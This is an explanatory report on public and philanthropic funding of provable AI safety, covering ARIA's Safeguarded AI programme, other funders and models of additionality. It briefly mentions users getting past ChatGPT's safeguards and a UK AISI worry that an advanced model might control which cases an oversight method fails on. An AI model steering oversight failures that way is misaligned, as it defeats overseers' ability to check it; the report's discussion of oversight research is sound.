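# Public and philanthropic funding of provable AI safety: does one displace, attract or free the other?

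## What is provable AI safety, and what does it mean for funding to be additional?

Provable AI safety, or guaranteed-safe AI, is research that seeks a checkable proof or a quantified bound showing that an AI system meets a stated safety requirement. It grew out of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking each step. Engineers already verify some aircraft controllers and medical-device software this way, but doing the same for modern AI is much harder. The largest known public commitment to provable AI safety is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Philanthropists also fund the area, and with that much public money already there, they have reason to ask what another philanthropic pound would achieve.

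### World model, specification, verifier

In most AI safety testing, testers try to provoke bad behaviour and the developer patches what they find, but nobody knows how many failures they missed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They propose AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

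*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, mentions a neural network that balances a power grid. The world model might be a set of equations for how the grid's frequency responds when demand jumps, a power station drops out or the neural network changes its instructions. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier then has to show that no sequence of events the world model allows will push the frequency outside that range. Simulating every sequence is infeasible, and a direct proof may be too.

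Ammann gets around this with a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number $V$ to every state of the grid, roughly its distance from equilibrium. Suppose that $V$ never rises while the network is in control, and that every state with $V$ below some threshold $c$ lies inside the safe band. Then if $V$ starts below $c$, it stays below $c$, and the grid stays safe. An AI system can search for a suitable $V$, and a small program that people already trust can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

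Guarantees vary in strength. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes proofs that something never happens, proofs that its probability stays below some figure, and weaker proofs that an estimate would converge on the right bound given enough computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read). They place ordinary testing near the bottom and look to levels 8 and above for strong guarantees.

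An obvious objection is that these guarantees all concern a model of the world, and models are wrong. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom *In response to critiques* quotes at length, notes that engineers could verify the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software but had no proof that it would land. The reply is that a model can be true without being exact. It can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees, for example, without giving the exact value. A monitor can also switch to a cautious backup controller when the data stop fitting the model. This reply seems right, but errors accumulate over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

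Specifications may be less reliable than the proofs built on them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents built on large language models, found that automatic translation from English into formal logic tends to produce statements that are well formed but often have the wrong meaning. Even a flawless proof of such a statement gives false assurance. The survey also found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to what people meant and useful for the task.

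### Three kinds of work that share the label

The definition above describes guarantees for AI systems themselves, as in the grid controller example, but in arguments about funding, "provable safety" often covers two other kinds of work.

One is AI-assisted verification of ordinary software and hardware, in which AI does the work of proving a program or chip correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark calls this "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and a simple checker confirms the result. This work is moving fast. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code built the correctness proof for one stage of a compiler. Researchers guided it and reviewed the result but wrote none of the proof directly. By November, *LLM-Assisted Verification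 in Dafny* (2026) had extended a similar approach to more than thirty algorithms in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. This work benefits AI safety indirectly, since verified software is harder to break into, even for people using AI.

The other is theory-led research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It produces theorems about methods of training and oversight. For example, *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes the question of when a weaker judge can get correct answers out of a stronger AI by having AI systems debate one another, and when that is provably impossible. Such a theorem does not certify any particular system. UK AISI expects such results to be one piece of a safety case, alongside other evidence. It also raises a worry that the mathematics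 does not resolve. Even if a method fails in only a small fraction of cases, a sufficiently advanced model might control which cases those are.

People in the field do not keep the three apart. In a 2025 survey of AI safety research, Shallow Review's entry *Guaranteed-Safe AI* lists ARIA together with a benchmark for vericoding, though theory-led "asymptotic guarantees" have a separate entry. The newsletter *January-February 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (Quinn, 2025) discussed whether the field had too much money and also presented a benchmark for verifying small programs. By the end of that year the newsletter had become *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), partly because Quinn found the original agenda "very scifi" and saw more to gain from plainer security work. ARIA made a similar change in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), in which the programme's then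 director widened its scope from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. When the AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project, a grant fund, Irving (2025) said in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that it wanted both theorists and experts in software verification.

A single total for "provable safety" can combine money for different people working on different problems, so a funder cannot assume that a surplus in one place will relieve a shortage in another. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) warned, for example, that the venture capital pouring into formal methods would not improve AI security by default.

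### What a grant adds

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without a particular funder's money. Suppose a university lab needs £1m to verify a grid controller, and a foundation pays. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. If ARIA would have paid for the same project six months later, the foundation's additional contribution is getting the proof six months sooner.

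Counterfactuals are hard to estimate even in fields with far better data. *The fungibility question* (2024), by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the chance that another large funder would step in to pay for preventive malaria medicine at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. That difference is one important reason GiveWell rates the programme at around 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto but only 11 times in Togo. When a reader asked where the percentages came from, a GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses".

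Funders also react to each other. Crowding out means other funders give less to a cause because one funder gives more. For example, a foundation might see ARIA's £59m and cancel its own verification grants. Crowding in means other funders give more in response. Another foundation might take the £59m as a sign that the field is serious and make its first grant. GiveWell compares the two to a wedding registry, where guests won't buy a toaster that someone has already bought, but may complete a set of cutlery that is half bought.

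GiveWell's terms for these effects recur in the literature on donations. *Revisiting leverage* (GiveWell, 2018) uses "leverage" for a funder's influence on how others allocate money; here it means only that a grant draws others' money into a programme. "Funging" happens when a grant crowds out another funder's money, freeing it for that funder's next choice. In GiveWell's (2021) example, a donor gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund anyway. GiveWell then has $50 more for malaria nets, so the donor has in effect bought nets.

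The marginal value of funding is the good the next pound does, which can differ from the average across all pounds spent. In another of GiveWell's illustrations, the first $1m spent on malaria nets goes where malaria is worst and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. A further $2m saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1m pays $8,000. Similarly, even if ARIA's £59m did a great deal of good, that would not show that the next pound would. That depends on the field's room for more funding, meaning how much more it can use before the next pound does less good than it would elsewhere.

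Measuring what funding adds also means counting its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 handing them out, and the program saves 1,000 lives. If the government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, the charity has added 750. Philanthropic money has an opportunity cost too.

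### More spending, more results, or different research

People who evaluate research policy split additionality further. OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* distinguishes extra spending on research, extra output from it, and changes in how the recipients go about it. These are usually called input, output and behavioural additionality, and a grant can produce one without another. If a foundation adds £1m to a lab's budget and nobody else cuts back, input additionality is £1m. But if the lab spends the money outbidding a neighbouring lab for the same two proof engineers, the field may have no more proofs than before. A grant might also leave total spending unchanged but persuade a group of pure mathematicians to start working on AI oversight, a behavioural change that could outlast the grant.

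SfTI, a New Zealand research programme, describes behavioural additionality as the learning and improved ways of working that come from taking part in a scheme. It cites a student's study of an older business-research subsidy, which found extra spending and output only inconsistently and found most of the benefit elsewhere. Behavioural effects are the easiest to claim without evidence. *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, a study of how evaluators use the concept, concluded that it lacks a proper unit of analysis, so it is often unclear whose behaviour to measure.

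Even so, much of what ARIA hopes for falls under this heading. Ammann expects the verified systems the programme pays for to be its most measurable result, but thinks its most consequential applications, if it succeeds, will come from other people building on its open-source tools after it ends. Counting the pounds spent, or even the proofs finished by the end of the programme, would miss most of that.

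### Redundant, more useful, or free to go elsewhere

Public funding of provable AI safety could affect philanthropic funding in three ways. It could make a donor's grant redundant, because the state would have paid for the same work anyway. It could make the grant more useful, because the state pays for things the donor's project needs. Or it could free a donor who cares about provable safety to fund another agenda and leave this one to the state.

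Public funding can displace philanthropy in one part of the field, attract it to another and free it for a third. Ammann's thesis describes the programme's tooling work as fully funded. More money for tools might still be useful, but a donor who paid to build the same ones again would probably add little. As proofs become easier to produce, knowing what to prove matters more, and *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* calls for funding an organisation to elicit specifications from people and check them. Public spending on proof tools plausibly makes such a grant more valuable, unless ARIA's own research on eliciting specifications meets that need first. Dalrymple and colleagues want a portfolio that runs from cheap testing to ambitious proofs, so a donor who thinks the state has covered the proofs could pay for testing without changing their view of the problem.

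The same pound can be both redundant and freed. A foundation whose charter ties it to formal methods loses out when the state takes over its best project, but a donor who can fund anything in AI safety loses only the difference in value between that project and their next choice.

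## How much public and philanthropic money goes to provable safety, and what does it buy?

ARIA has changed its plans for the £59m behind Safeguarded AI since 2024. It has dropped two planned funding rounds worth about £26m, put more money into proof tools and made cybersecurity the main application. Philanthropists and other public bodies add smaller or less specific sums, much of which also pays for other kinds of research.

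### What ARIA planned to buy

ARIA originally wanted to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would check what another, possibly unsafe AI proposed to do and let through only what it could show to be safe enough. It split the programme into three technical areas. Scaffolding, which ARIA now calls tooling, would produce the mathematical languages and software for writing world models and specifications. Machine learning would adapt frontier AI models to help build the world models, search for proofs and train controllers. Applications would try out the results on real problems, such as balancing a power grid or running a clinical trial. ARIA offered the money in stages:

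| Funding round | Opened | Sum offered | Teams planned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (scaffolding) | April 2024 | Up to £3.5m for the first year | 10–16 | Some projects still active in September 2026, others closed |
| Applications, phase 1 | August 2024 | £5.4m | About 10 | Nine teams funded |
| Applications, phase 2 | Never opened | £8.2–8.4m | 2–4 | Cancelled in early 2026 |
| Proof software and user interfaces (scaffolding) | By early 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 | Work continues |
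| Social and institutional questions, phase 1 (scaffolding) | By early 2025 | £3.4m | 2–6 | Six teams funded |
| Machine learning, phase 1 | April 2025 | £1m | Up to 5 | A handful of teams funded to write full proposals |
| Machine learning, phase 2 | June 2025 | £18m | 1 | Cancelled in November 2025 |

These rounds total about £54m. The remaining £5m or so presumably had to cover the later years of theory work and a planned second phase on social questions.

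The theory money funded small academic projects. If ARIA made the 10 to 16 awards it expected, they averaged between £220,000 and £350,000 for the first year. Three went to Oxford, totalling just over £1m, according to the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*. Sam Staton's project applies category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate to each other, to probability. Alessandro Abate's project aims to certify AI agents formally. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists both as active and the third Oxford project as closed. It also lists Vanessa Kosoy's work on "learning-theoretic AI safety" as closed. That work is closer to theory-led alignment research than to verifying a particular system.

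ARIA wanted the first applications projects to learn what users needed, find data and draft models by hand, because the AI tools that would eventually do the drafting did not exist yet. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and built mathematical models of those chains. Another team set out to use PRISM, an existing verification tool, to check AI systems that run business processes (University of Oxford, 2025). ARIA expected deployable products to come from the second phase, so cancelling that phase left the pilots without the follow-on funding ARIA had designed them for.

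### Why ARIA cancelled its largest award

ARIA intended the £18m machine-learning award for a single UK non-profit. For-profit companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do so. ARIA made this rule because it thought the resulting AI might be dangerous in the wrong hands and wanted strong governance and security. In its first machine-learning call, it warned that its standards were high enough that it might fund nobody. Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA stopped the selection in November.

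David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme and had led the writing of the 2024 framework for guaranteed-safe AI, explained the decision in an interview with ARIA. He thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. He also thought a dedicated team had become much less valuable, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities it would have developed. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and its chief executive soon agreed.

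Dalrymple was judging additionality, and so far he looks right about the capability itself. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Google DeepMind writing about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. But the award would also have created an independent institution with unusual safeguards, which better AI models do not provide by default.

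The cancellation also affected other funders. ARIA required applicants to show that, if they won, other sources would contribute at least £3.6m, equal to a fifth of the award. Those pledges depended on ARIA's money, so the cancellation released the funders from them, and any philanthropist who had promised a share could spend it elsewhere. The project lost both the public and the private money, which together would have come to at least £21.6m.

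### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications. The original aim was to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. This made most sense if developers might keep the most dangerous dual-use AI off the open market, and ARIA concluded from events that they would not. It let the existing pilots finish and considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well.

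Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over from Dalrymple, who became its technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, she moved the £18m into tooling, to widen the tools' scope and speed up their development. She also judged that countries had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper workflow for powerful AI, and she turned the programme towards societal resilience, which means making software, hardware and infrastructure harder to break even without such an agreement. At that point tooling was fully funded, but the programme still had money to allocate to applications.

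ARIA also renumbered the technical areas, so its older documents are easy to misread. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning until the cancellation and now means applications, which used to be Technical Area 3. The £18m listed for "TA2" in a 2025 document was therefore for machine learning, not applications.

The money for applications went to cybersecurity. In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for three to six teams, at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each, and a separate "red team", which would get £2m to £3m to attack what the others built. ARIA has since put £22m into eight projects, an average of £2.75m each. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

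ARIA designed the work around eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it has certain security properties. The red team, which can watch this work, then spends a week trying to break the component. In the last week, the builders review the attacks and choose their next target. The attacks may reveal a way to attack the component that neither the specification nor the threat model covers.

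Much of this money may go on computing. ARIA expects a typical team to have only two to four people and to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. A project that runs from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 has time for eight cycles, so its computing could cost up to £1.6m, more than half of the average award. ARIA estimates that the original proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 9,300 lines of code, took around 27 person-years, and it is betting that AI can replace most of that labour.

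ARIA's choice of cybersecurity reversed an earlier decision. In 2024 ARIA left verified software out of its applications call because it thought the AI community already saw such software as possible and valuable, while its own mission was to change people's minds about what was possible. It planned a separate call that would be open to such proposals. By 2026 AI had made cyberattacks cheaper and proofs easier to write, so the new priority is reasonable. But it moved money away from guarantees for AI systems that control physical things and towards work that ARIA had thought others already valued.

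The £18m for machine learning and about £8m for the second phase of applications, together roughly 45% of the £59m, changed purpose within about two years of the programme's launch. A philanthropist who decided in 2024 not to fund grid controllers because ARIA was going to pay for them would have been wrong by early 2026.

### What ARIA has committed and what it has spent

The £59m is the programme's stated budget, but the published parts add up to £67.5m, which is £8.5m more. The original scaffolding rounds offered £21.1m, and Ammann moved another £18m there, making £39.1m for tooling. The rest is £22m for cybersecurity, £5.4m for the applications pilots and £1m for the machine-learning proposals. Some awards may have been smaller than the sums offered, or the cybersecurity projects may have drawn on money from outside the original budget. Until the difference can be checked against ARIA's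 accounts, it is safest to use £59m as the total and not add later announcements to it.

Spending lags behind commitments. The machine-learning proposals are finished, and ARIA planned for the applications pilots to end by March 2026, so ARIA has probably spent most of the money for both. The cybersecurity projects have barely begun. If all eight started on 1 September 2026 and spend evenly over 15 months, they would have spent about £4.4m of their £22m by the end of November.

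ARIA may make more awards, as it is still accepting cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis. It expects to fund only a few and may fund none in a given cycle. It set 31 October 2026 as the cut-off for one batch and promised those applicants an answer by 30 November.

### Other public money

ARIA also funds Scaling Trust, a related programme for AI agents that negotiate and trade on people's behalf. Granted AI, a grants-information service, puts its budget at nearly £50m, with individual projects receiving between £100,000 and £3m. Only part of this counts as provable-safety funding, because the programme pays for open-source agents and other tools as well as research on formal security guarantees.

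The main public source of funding for theory-led alignment research is the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund to which philanthropists and companies also contribute. It awarded £27m to 60 projects in eight countries, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026). The projects range from learning theory to economics and cognitive science, so only some of them involve proving theorems.

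Public bodies also pay for proofs of ordinary software without calling the work AI safety. In August 2026 Proofcraft, a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, finished proving that the seL4 kernel, on a widely used type of processor, stops one program from learning another's information without permission (Proofcraft, 2026). The company credits continued support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre but gives no sum. About a decade ago, the HACMS programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that formally verified components, including seL4, could withstand determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. DARPA later started AI Quantified, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10.9m for research on safe learning-enabled systems, some of it from the philanthropic funder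 Open Philanthropy.

The UK's October 2026 package for AI security is much larger. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120m for the AI Security Institute, £60m for a National Cyber Shield and £70m for a centre for finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The Treasury does not earmark any of this £250m for formal verification, so a donor should not count it as provable-safety funding yet. Some could go to formal verification, perhaps through the institute's research or the Cyber Shield's £25m challenge fund for British companies.

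### Philanthropic money

Total philanthropic spending on provable safety is harder to determine than ARIA's, because donors usually fund an organisation or a broad research theme of which provable safety is only a part.

LawZero is the biggest case. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, launched this non-profit in June 2025 with about $30m from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals, and that could block another AI's action if the estimated risk of harm were too high. This resembles the gatekeeper ARIA first had in mind, but the guarantees would be weaker than a proof because they would depend on how good the estimates were. LawZero also has a grant from the Alignment Project, so its funding is not purely philanthropic.

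The AI for Math Fund is nearer to software verification. Renaissance Philanthropy runs it with money from the trading firm XTX Markets, and in September 2025 the fund announced $18m for 29 projects. The projects build tools and datasets for mathematicians, but many of the proof assistants and AI provers also work on software. This benefits AI safety incidentally, so a donor who cares only about safety would count only a small part of the $18m.

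Schmidt Sciences announced $10m in early 2025 for 27 projects on the science of AI safety, a programme that covers testing and understanding AI systems generally. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, also makes grants across AI safety, as well as other causes, and has no separate budget for provable safety. Adding these funders' totals to LawZero's would count some money twice, because Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn also gave to LawZero.

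Smaller organisations matter more than their budgets suggest. Atlas Computing works on tools for writing and checking specifications, and the Beneficial AI Foundation, co-founded by Tegmark, promotes vericoding. Totals that omit grants to such groups undercount philanthropic funding, most of all in the part of the field where a modest grant could make the most difference.

### The ledger

| Kind of work | Funder | Sum | Date | Status |
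|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for AI systems | ARIA, Safeguarded AI apart from cybersecurity | About £37m | 2024–27 | Committed, partly spent; the tools also serve software verification |
| Guarantees for AI systems | ARIA, Scaling Trust | Nearly £50m | 2026 | Budget, only partly for formal guarantees |
| Guarantees for AI systems | Donors to LawZero | About $30m | June 2025 | Raised, also covers other research |
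| Guarantees for AI systems | NSF with Open Philanthropy | $10.9m | 2023 | Awarded |
| Software and hardware verification | ARIA, cybersecurity projects | £22m | 2026–27 | Committed, mostly unspent |
| Software and hardware verification | National Cyber Security Centre, seL4 proofs | Not stated | August 2026 | Proof completed |
| Software and hardware verification | AI for Math Fund | $18m | September 2025 | Awarded, mainly for mathematics |
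| Theory-led alignment research | Alignment Project | £27m | March 2026 | Awarded from pooled public and private money |
| General AI safety and security | Schmidt Sciences | $10m | Early 2025 | Awarded |
| General AI safety and security | HM Treasury | £250m | October 2026 | Announced, none earmarked for provable safety |

The £37m is what remains of the £59m if the cybersecurity projects came out of it.

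The public share of the field's funding depends on which rows are included. The shares below use an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, exclude the NSF's older awards and count the Alignment Project as wholly public.

| What counts | Public | Philanthropic | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI apart from cybersecurity, and LawZero | £37m | £23m | 62% |
| All of Safeguarded AI, LawZero and the AI for Math Fund | £59m | £37m | 62% |
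| The same, with Scaling Trust and the Alignment Project | £136m | £37m | 79% |
| The same, with general AI safety and security money | £386m | £45m | 90% |

The first figure, a 62% public share, depends almost entirely on LawZero. Readers who think LawZero's probability estimates fall short of a guarantee would exclude it, which would raise the public share in that row to 100%. The 79% is probably too high, since private donors paid for some of the Alignment Project. If none of the project's £27m were public, the share would be 63%. The 90% is mostly due to a Treasury package that may never fund any proofs.

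The second of the four rows is the most useful for most grant decisions because it covers proofs about both AI and software but excludes general security spending. But a 62% public share doesn't show whether a particular project has any funding.

One such gap may open when Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027. Under the 2025 plan, the teams building ARIA's proof software would finish that autumn and hand the code to the new machine-learning organisation to maintain, but that organisation will not exist. Ammann says the programme's unanswered questions include how to maintain, document and govern the open-source tools, and whether to open another call for applications in 2027.

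## How do you work out what a philanthropic pound adds when a government already pays?

To work out what one more pound would do, a donor has to estimate how much good a project would do on top of what other funders have already committed to, and how likely the government was to pay for it anyway. Public money affects both estimates, so it is easy to count the same public pounds twice.

### How fast the value of money falls

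A cause can have great need but little room for more funding. GiveWell argued that more donations to Smile Train, a surgery charity, would not necessarily pay for more operations, because the charity was short of surgeons. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort had no room for more funding, because the Japanese government could already afford the best response possible.

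GiveWell estimates a charity's room for more funding by asking what it would do at several levels of total funding, and later checks whether it did so. A donor could ask a verification lab what it would do with £1m, and what it would add with £2m or £5m. The answers would give a rough returns curve for that lab. For a whole field, people usually have to assume the curve's shape.

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending brings the same gain. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for applying this assumption to research. Suppose a field has about equal numbers of problems that cost £100,000, £1m and £10m to solve, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. If researchers start with the easiest, each tier costs ten times as much as the one before and brings the same total benefit. The result is similar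 if they know nothing about the problems' difficulty and work on all of them at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulated fields, a fivefold increase in spending cut the marginal return to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns.

Logarithmic returns lead to a simple formula:

$$\text{value of the next pound} = \frac{A}{k+x}$$

Here $x$ is what other funders spend, $k$ is the work the field had before they arrived, and $A$ is a scale factor that cancels out of comparisons. Suppose that $k$ is £10m and that ARIA's £59m raises $x$ from £5m to £64m. The value of the next pound then falls by about 80%, from $A/15$ to $A/74$.

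That result is sensitive to assumptions nobody has measured for provable safety:

| Assumption | Cut in the value of the next pound |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns, k = £1m | 91% |
| Logarithmic returns, k = £10m | 80% |
| Logarithmic returns, k = £50m | 52% |
| Flatter returns, k = £10m | 45% |

The flatter curve raises the fraction $1/(k+x)$ to the power 0.375. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy used this exponent in 2021 to model GiveWell's returns, though Open Philanthropy tends to treat grantmaking as logarithmic. A flatter curve suits a field with many opportunities only slightly worse than the last one funded.

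Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than all the others. Provable AI safety is young, and some of its backers mainly hope for one large result, a practical way to certify powerful AI. The 80% figure therefore illustrates how much public money could matter, but is a poor estimate of its actual effect.

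The formula's $x$ should include only money for similar work. If only £5m of the £59m went to the kind of project a donor has in mind, $x$ would rise from £5m to £10m, and the value of the next pound would fall by just 25%.

### When public money makes a grant more valuable

The curve above treats public and philanthropic pounds as interchangeable. Sometimes they buy different things that work better together. A simple model of this is

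$$\text{output} = \sqrt{P \cdot F}$$

where $P$ is public money and $F$ is philanthropic money. With £4m of each, output is 4. If the government raises $P$ to £64m and $F$ stays at £4m, output rises to 16. The marginal value of philanthropic money is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{P/F}$, so it quadruples from 0.5 to 2. The next public pound, meanwhile, falls in value from 0.5 to 0.125, because philanthropic money is now the scarce input.

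The same thing happens in reverse when governments withdraw. GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025) describes a charity that distributes therapeutic food to malnourished people in Cameroon. The charity needs a working supply chain to bring the food into the country, and US aid paid for some of the systems such programmes rely on. When that aid shrinks, a philanthropic grant for distribution may achieve less, even though the need has grown.

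Public money may not make a grant more valuable, even when the two are complementary inputs, because each extra unit of output may matter less than the last. Suppose that the value of the field's work is the logarithm of its output. Since $\ln\sqrt{P \cdot F} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln P + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln F$, the marginal value of philanthropic money is $1/(2F)$, however much the government spends. Public money increases the output that the donor's next pound adds, but reduces the value of each extra unit of output by the same proportion. If we restore the £10m allowance for earlier work, so that value is $A\ln(10+\sqrt{P \cdot F})$, raising $P$ from £4m to £64m makes the donor's next pound about 2.2 times as valuable, instead of four times.

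Shared tools can raise or lower the value of a philanthropic grant. ARIA's tooling work, which is already fully funded, makes a grant to build similar proof software less valuable but a grant to apply that software to a new problem more valuable. A donor choosing between those two grants should therefore use a different returns curve for each.

Fixed costs make it more likely that government funding increases what a philanthropic pound adds. Suppose proof tools cost £8m to build, and verifying each grid controller with them costs another £1m. A foundation with £4m couldn't verify any controllers by itself, but it could verify four if the government built the tools. This works only if the foundation can use the tools and somebody maintains them.

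When a project needs a minimum sum to start, what a donation adds depends on exactly how much others give. Suppose a new verification institute needs £10m to open. If the government gives £8m, a donor's £2m allows it to open. If the government gives only £3m, the donor's £2m achieves nothing until someone finds another £5m. If the government gives the full £10m, the institute opens anyway, and the donor's £2m adds only what it can do with the extra money.

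*Concave and convex altruism*, another forum essay, explains why such projects call for coordination. Where returns diminish steadily, each donor can choose the best grant at the margin. Where returns rise at first, ten donors who each fund a different project may finish none of them, while the same money in one project could achieve a lot. Returns on many projects follow an S-shaped curve, rising early and diminishing later. In the early stages, a small grant can look poor when a much larger one would be excellent.

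For provable safety, the curve of diminishing returns probably fits a donor who wants to fund more of what ARIA already funds. The complementary curve fits better when a grant uses ARIA's results or supplies something they need to be useful. Neither curve fits if both funders are competing for the same few people, since public funding may then tie up the people the philanthropic project needs.

### Would the government have paid anyway?

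The curves help to estimate a project's value if it goes ahead, but not whether it would have gone ahead without the donor. For that, funders use a second formula:

$$\text{value per pound} = (1-p)\,v + p\,g$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the government would have paid for the project anyway, $v$ is the project's value per pound, and $g$ is the value per pound of whatever the government does with the money it saves. The donor adds the project's value if the government would not have paid, and otherwise in effect funds the government's next choice.

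Suppose the project does 10 units of good per pound, the freed public money would do 0.5, and the donor's next-best grant would do 5.

| Chance the government would have paid | Calculation | Value per pound | Better than the next-best grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 8.1 | Yes |
| 65% | 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 0.5 | About 3.8 | No |

The break-even chance is 53%. Above that, the donor should choose the other grant, even though this project looks twice as good.

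The 5, the value of the next-best use of the money, matters as much as the 10. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) aims to use a single bar across its causes. It tries to move money between them until the last dollar does about equal good in each, which Oehlsen (2024) calls equalising marginal philanthropic returns in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*. A foundation that works this way can use its bar as the next-best value. One that can fund only formal methods needs a lower figure if its other options are worse.

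The value of the freed money can also change the decision. At a 65% chance of replacement, the grant beats its rival if each freed pound does more than about 2.3 units of good, which could happen if the money stays in the field. GiveWell argues similarly that even if other funders would always pay for a particular malaria net distribution, a donor who pays for it could still increase the total number of nets, because the world is short of them and the other funders could buy nets for somewhere else.

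*Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a report for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, describes the extreme case of this idea. If a group of funders shares one budget and one ranking of projects, an outsider who pays for a project they would have funded anyway frees their money for the next project on the list. The gift then adds exactly the value of that next project, however good the one the outsider chose. Flynn-Do notes that real funders disagree, lack information and sometimes do not react to the gift at all, in which case a project may end up with more money than it can use.

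A government that has already signed contracts may well not react to a philanthropic grant. If ARIA has committed money to a set of proof tools and a foundation pays for similar ones, ARIA may not be able to redirect its money, and the field then has two sets of tools. ARIA's committed money belongs in $x$, where it lowers the project's value $v$. The chance $p$ should cover only money that the government has not yet committed and would redirect. A donor who lowers $v$ because of ARIA's £59m, and then sets $p$ high because ARIA "already funds this", counts the same money against the project twice.

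Restricting a gift to one project does not prevent displacement either, because the recipient may move its own unrestricted money elsewhere. GiveWell takes 5% off its estimate for Malaria Consortium, a charity that provides preventive malaria medicine, to allow for this. It knows of one occasion when the charity could have sought funding for that programme but sought it for another because the first was relatively well funded. Similarly, a university lab with a new philanthropic grant might use its next application to ARIA for something else.

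### When the government would have paid later

Replacement can be late or partial, though the formula treats it as a yes-or-no event. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) followed up five distributions of malaria nets that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) had considered in 2012 and 2013 but not funded. Other funders filled one gap within a couple of months and two after six to nine months. In Togo the delay was at least 18 months, and areas with less malaria went without. In Cameroon it was about three years, and an expert GiveWell consulted thought the ageing nets had probably contributed to an upsurge in malaria.

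On a yes-or-no count, other funders stepped in all five times, so $p$ would be 100% and AMF's money would have added only what those funders did with theirs. But children would have slept under nets months or years sooner. GiveWell had not established that a lack of money caused all of the delays, and five cases are too few for a reliable average. Even so, they are a good reason to add the value of an earlier start, $d$, to the formula:

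$$\text{value per pound} = (1-p)\,v + p\,(g+d)$$

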